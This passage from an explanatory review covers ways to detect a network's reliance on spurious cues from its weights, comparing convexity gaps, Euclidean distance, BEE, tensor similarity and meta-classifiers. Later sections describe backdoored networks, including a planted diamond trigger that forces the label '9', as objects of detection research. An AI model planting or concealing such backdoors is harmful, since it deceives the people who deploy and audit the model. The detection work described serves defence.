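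Relabelling also provides a control, because a network and its relabelled copy run the same version of the algorithm at different frequencies. A barrier between them therefore cannot come from the difference between Clock and Pizza. The table shows the results expected if alignment works well.

| Pair | If barriers track the version | If barriers track frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, same frequencies | Low | Low |
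| Same version, different frequencies | Low | High |
| Clock and Pizza, same frequencies | High | Low |
| Clock and Pizza, different frequencies | High | High |

Before measuring each barrier, researchers should align the networks by reordering neurons and attention heads and rotating the residual stream. They should report accuracy and cross-entropy, then measure cross-entropy again after rescaling the interpolated network's outputs. Without the rescaling, a cross-entropy barrier might only mean that interpolation had shrunk the outputs, as it does in the calculation with squared activations.

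If only the third and fourth rows had barriers, the distinction between Clock and Pizza would matter for connectivity, regardless of any more abstract similarities between the two kinds of network. If only the second and fourth rows had barriers, connectivity would depend on a finer detail than most researchers mean when they say that two networks share an algorithm.

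## Detecting reliance on a spurious cue from a network's weights

Developers cannot test a text or photograph classifier on every possible input, as researchers can with a modular-addition network, and they often have no diagnostic set for the cue that will cause trouble. If networks that rely on a cue occupy a different region of weight space from networks that ignore it, developers could look for that reliance in the weights instead.

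The BERT experiments suggest one way to detect reliance on a spurious cue. Juneja and colleagues clustered their networks without using HANS, and the clusters differed in how much their networks relied on word matching. Other methods analyze a network's weights directly, without interpolating to other networks.

### Placing a network among reference networks

Turned into a detection procedure, the BERT experiments would have six steps:

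1. Fine-tune many reference networks, such as 100, from the same pretrained weights, with different random seeds.
2. Interpolate between each pair in steps of one tenth, which gives nine networks between the two endpoints.
3. Measure the loss of all 11 networks on the same 512 random in-distribution examples.
4. Use these 11 losses to calculate the pair's convexity gap.
5. Divide the reference networks into clusters, using the convexity gap as the distance between them.
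6. Measure the gaps between a new network and all the reference networks, and check which cluster it is closer to.

Juneja and colleagues carried out the first five steps. They clustered all their networks together and did not place any new ones, so nobody knows how accurate the last step would be.

Comparing every pair in a set of 100 networks took 114 GPU-hours each time (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor). Comparing one new network with 100 existing ones should take between 1 and 2.5 GPU-hours, depending on whether the 114 GPU-hours cover each pair twice or once. Training the reference networks takes more computation. Fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT on the question-pair task took about 500 GPU-hours.

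### How well position predicts HANS accuracy

With 256 examples per line, a network's position relative to the two cluster centres had a correlation of −0.65 with its lexical-overlap accuracy, so position accounted for about 42% of the variation in accuracy. The sign of the correlation is arbitrary because it depends on which cluster comes first.

Cluster membership alone accounts for about 29% of the variation, judging by the clusters' sizes, means and standard deviations. A network's exact position is therefore more informative than its cluster, but it gives only a rough prediction. Guessing the average score for every network gives a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Predicting from position, with a correlation of 0.65, reduces this to about 9 points.

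Convexity gaps in the training loss also predict HANS accuracy, so a developer could use the procedure without setting aside labelled examples. The link with HANS therefore does not depend on the particular validation examples used in the main analysis.

### Other ways to measure the distance between networks

Juneja and colleagues compared the convexity gap with four simpler measures.

| Measure | What it requires | Relation to lexical-overlap accuracy |
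|---|---|---|
| Convexity gap | Pairs of networks and labelled examples | −0.65 with 256 examples, stronger with 512 |
| Ordinary loss barrier | Pairs of networks and labelled examples | −0.49 |
| Area under the loss curve | Pairs of networks and labelled examples | −0.49, with less distinct clusters |
| Sharpness | One network and labelled examples | Weak |
| Euclidean distance | Pairs of networks only | Strong, with very distinct clusters |

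To calculate the area, they subtracted the lowest loss on the line from the loss at every point and measured the area under the resulting curve. This can make well-connected networks look far apart. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The curve is a simple bowl, so the barrier and the convexity gap are both zero, but the area is 0.1. The losses used earlier to illustrate the convexity gap (0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5) have a gap of 0.15 but a smaller area, about 0.09.

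Juneja and colleagues tested whether networks that match words lie in narrower valleys, which could make the loss rise on lines leading away from them. They measured sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises around a single network, by using 8,192 gradient steps to search for the highest loss while letting each weight $w$ change by at most $0.00001\,(|w|+1)$. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than position did, which counts against this explanation.

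### Why plain distance is a serious rival

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It requires no examples or interpolated networks, so it takes almost no compute compared with 114 GPU-hours. If it predicts heuristics as well as the convexity gap does, there is little practical reason to measure the loss between networks.

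It also raises doubt about what the convexity gap measures. Juneja and colleagues consider an extreme case with no separate basins, where all the networks lie around the edge of one round hill of high loss. Every line across the hill would have a similar loss profile, and the gap between two networks would depend only on the distance between them.

They reply that the shape of the loss surface determines how far apart networks end up, and not the reverse. They also plot distance against convexity gap and find that distance rises more steeply with the gap for pairs in the same cluster than for pairs in different clusters. If the relationship does differ between the two kinds of pair, the gap must depend on something besides distance. They acknowledge that the plot does not sharply separate the two kinds of pair.

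The difference in slope is weak evidence, however, because a single curved relationship could also produce it. Suppose the gap is always proportional to the square of the distance. Distance is then proportional to the square root of the gap, so it rises steeply when the gap is small and slowly when the gap is large. Pairs in the same cluster have smaller gaps, so they would have the steeper slope even if distance determined the gap completely. A better test would compare pairs that are equally far apart. If those in different clusters had larger gaps, the gap would contain information that distance does not.

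Distance probably works here because the networks started from the same pretrained weights and were trained in nearly the same way. It would be less reliable for a network trained with a higher learning rate, which could move far from the reference networks without changing its strategy. The convexity gap might handle this case better, because a network can move far and still stay in the same basin. Barriers and distance were almost unrelated in the fine-tuned language models that Kwok and colleagues studied, so the two measures can disagree.

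### Clusters do not reveal which networks use the cue

Neither measure shows which cluster relies on the spurious cue. Suppose a network has one input for an animal's shape and one for the colour of the ground, and in the training photos both inputs are +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. If we swap the weights attached to the two inputs in each of any collection of networks trained on these photos, the networks' outputs on the photos stay the same because the two inputs are always equal. The interpolated networks' outputs on the photos also stay the same, because swapping before interpolation gives the same weights as swapping afterwards.

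All the convexity gaps and Euclidean distances therefore stay the same, but the networks that relied on shape now rely on colour, and vice versa. No calculation that uses only the gaps and distances can distinguish the original collection from the swapped one.

The size of a cluster also doesn't show whether its networks rely on a spurious cue. On MNLI, the small cluster did worse on lexical overlap, while on the grammar task, the one network in the small cluster had the best out-of-distribution score. Juneja and colleagues used HANS to interpret the MNLI clusters. They also used it to evaluate their method, comparing the convexity gap with rival measures partly by how well each one predicted HANS accuracy.

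Clustering can still save work, because a developer could closely examine one or two networks from each cluster instead of all 100. But this helps only if the reference networks differ in their use of the cue.

Suppose they do not. The table shows two sets of three simple networks. Each network multiplies the shape and colour inputs by two weights and adds the results.

| Weights on shape and colour | Convexity gaps | Distances between networks | Accuracy when colour is misleading |
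|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9), (0.05, 0.95), (0, 1) | All 0 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.14 | 0% |
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.95, 0.05), (1, 0) | All 0 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.14 | 100% |

All six networks classify every training photo correctly. When a cow stands on sand, its shape input is +1 and its colour input is −1, so the network with weights (0.1, 0.9) outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and classifies the cow as a camel. The other two networks in the first row make the same mistake, while all those in the second row classify it correctly. The gaps and distances are identical in both rows. A new network that also relied on colour would match the first set, and these measurements would not reveal the problem.

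Simplicity bias probably makes this situation common. If the cue is simple and almost always present, every reference network may learn it. Clustering would still produce two groups, as it did with the RoBERTa copies, but those groups might be unrelated to the cue.

Anyone who can remove the cue from the data can test the new network on the altered data. This is simpler than adding reference networks that ignore the cue, like those that Lubana and colleagues trained on images without it.

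### Naming a cue from the final layer

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method that avoids this problem by comparing a network's weights with words instead of with other networks. BEE uses a pretrained model such as CLIP, which converts images and text into lists of numbers (embeddings), with similar embeddings for pictures and phrases that have related meanings.

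BEE trains one new layer on top of the frozen embeddings, with a list of weights for each class. Each list starts out equal to the embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck". During training, the weights for "fire truck" move towards whatever else helps to identify fire trucks in the training set, which may include firefighters.

To find out where the weights have moved, BEE generates captions for the training images and extracts phrases from them. A language model and a dictionary of word relationships remove phrases that describe one of the classes. BEE then scores each remaining concept $c$ for each class $k$:

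$$s_{k,c}=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{j}\,w_j\cdot M(c),$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$ and $M(c)$ is the concept's embedding. The subtraction removes concepts that are similar to every class. For example, if "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire-truck weights, 0.10 to the lobster weights and 0.05 to the peafowl weights, its score for fire trucks is 0.25. BEE reports the highest-scoring concepts, with a cut-off at the point where the ranked scores level off.

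Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet. To test three of the cues BEE found, they generated 1,000 images for each prompt, with and without the cue, and checked the images by hand.

| Animal in the image | Added cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Class that BEE linked to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck (93.4% of answers) |
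| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword (36.6%) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster (37.2%) |

The peafowl result is very convincing because almost all the errors were the one BEE predicted. For the Bernese mountain dog, more than half of the answers were neither the dog nor the lobster, so some of the drop may come from adding food to the picture. Adding an unrelated object instead would show how much.

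Many other ImageNet classifiers also made mistakes on these images, and Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the cues come mainly from the dataset. The training method matters too, since two sets of weights for the same architecture, ResNet-50, correctly classified 30.1% and 80.1% of the images of peafowl with firemen. A small version of EfficientNetV2 correctly classified 98.3%.

BEE does not need examples in which the cue is misleading, but its standard experiments still used some. Păduraru and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and the usual Waterbirds validation set includes birds on the wrong background. In a stricter test, they removed such counterexamples from the datasets, used BEE to name the cues, and then retrained the layer with a penalty for associating those cues with one class more than another. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination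 of bird and background rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they penalised random concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3% on online comments but barely changed on CelebA.

BEE still uses some outside knowledge through CLIP, which learned what forests and firefighters look like from other data. This knowledge lets BEE name a cue that every training image contains, but it also limits the method to cues that have a name and that the caption model detects. BEE would probably miss a small planted box whose position indicates the class, and Păduraru and colleagues note that pixel-level cues can disappear from the embeddings.

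*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) presents a related method for cues that are hard to describe in words but have been recorded, such as which scanner produced a medical image. The method trains one final layer to make the main prediction, such as a diagnosis, and another to identify the scanner, then checks whether the two layers' weights point in similar directions. In a classifier that recognizes parts of a fetus in ultrasound images, the features were good enough to identify the scanner 76.8% of the time, but the two sets of weights were almost unrelated, so the classifier made little use of the scanner information.

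As a check, training images were selected so that most images of each body part came from one scanner. The weights became more similar, although accuracy stayed about the same. This test needs no out-of-distribution images, but someone has to suspect that the scanner is a spurious cue and have scanner labels.

### Comparing whole networks without data

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks across all their weights, using a measure called tensor similarity. The measure works only for networks that multiply values together instead of applying functions such as ReLU. The outputs of such a network are polynomials in its inputs, with coefficients that can be calculated from the weights. Reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the polynomials, so the comparison doesn't require searching for the best alignment between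 the two networks' neurons.

For two networks $A$ and $B$, tensor similarity is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|B(x)\|^2}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ made of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. This average can be worked out exactly from the weights, without generating any inputs. The similarity is 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's.

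For example, suppose a clean network computes $x_1x_2$ and a backdoored copy computes $x_1x_2+x_1x_3$, where $x_3$ is a pixel that is 0 unless the trigger is present. The two networks give identical outputs on clean images. But on random inputs, the product of their outputs averages 1, and their mean squared outputs are 1 and 2, so their similarity is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads house numbers. Partway through training, they began stamping a black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, and it classified 81% of clean test images correctly. They then compared copies of the network saved before and after this change. The table shows how much more similar the copies were within each period than between periods, so a higher number means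 the measure detected the backdoor more clearly.

| Measure | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change much better than clean images did, and it also identified the affected digit. Images with the diamond gave the clearest result, but using them requires knowing the trigger. The tensor similarity calculation uses no real images, but its random inputs play a similar role to out-of-distribution images because they include pixel combinations that never occur in clean photographs. But a mechanism that responds only weakly to random noise would barely affect the score.

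The experiment compared saved copies from one training run. A developer with a single downloaded network would have no earlier copy to compare it with, and would need to know how much two clean networks normally differ. The measure also does not apply to BERT or most current language models, because they do not compute polynomials. The largest network in the paper was a language model with two layers and about 2.9 million weights.

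### Training a classifier on other networks' weights

Another approach is to treat the weights as data. Researchers train many networks, some with a known bias, and then train a second classifier, often called a *meta-classifier*, to recognize the biased ones from their weights.

In *IFBiD*, Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021) created 36,000 biased networks that recognize handwritten digits and 48,000 that classify faces by gender. Colour was the spurious cue in the digit images. According to Serna's (2022) presentation of the method, the team selected biased subsets of the training data, trained many networks on each, and trained a detector to identify the subset from a network's weights. Once trained, the detector needs only a network's weights as input.

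*Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection* (Serna, Morales and Fierrez, 2026) extended this work to more than 127,000 networks and varied how strongly the training data were biased. Detection became steadily less accurate as the data approached balance, so the method is least reliable for weak biases, which are also the hardest to notice in other ways.

Smaller collections can be enough for simple networks. *MLDS* (2021) trained its classifiers on 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks of each of five types, and tested them on another 200 of each. The classifiers were highly accurate on four of the types but did poorly on the fifth, whose normal and backdoored networks did not form separate clusters.

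*Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020) suggests why so many examples may be necessary. It trained ten networks with the same architecture, made 1,000 small random changes to the weights of each, and recorded how each change affected the network's bias. The weights that mattered most were different in every network, so a meta-classifier cannot simply learn to check certain weights, at least when the networks start from different random values.

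These detectors do not need out-of-distribution examples to examine a new network, but training them involves a similar requirement, because researchers must control how often the cue appears in a network's training data to label that network as biased or unbiased. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) notes that meta-classifiers for backdoors likewise usually require both poisoned and clean networks. A detector trained on digit colours has also not been trained to recognise reliance on image backgrounds.

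Some methods use only clean networks as references. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) trains several face-recognition networks on clean data, models the distribution of their weights, and flags any network whose weights fall outside it. It detected every backdoored network in its tests. This works for backdoors because the attacker has altered a dataset that is also available in clean form. A natural spurious cue is normally in the original dataset, so the reference networks would learn it too, and a network that ignored the cue would look unusual instead.

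Later meta-classifiers handle differences in neuron order better. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, represent the computation leading up to a layer as a graph, so reordering the neurons only relabels its nodes. From two such graphs, their system predicts how similar the layers' activations are, even for networks it has not seen. It is trained on activations measured on a fixed set of inputs. If shape and background always agree in those inputs, networks that use different cues may have similar activations, and the system would learn to rate them as similar. Lin and colleagues did not test it on spurious cues. Adding images in which the cues conflict to the fixed set could let the system learn which differences in the weights matter for those images.
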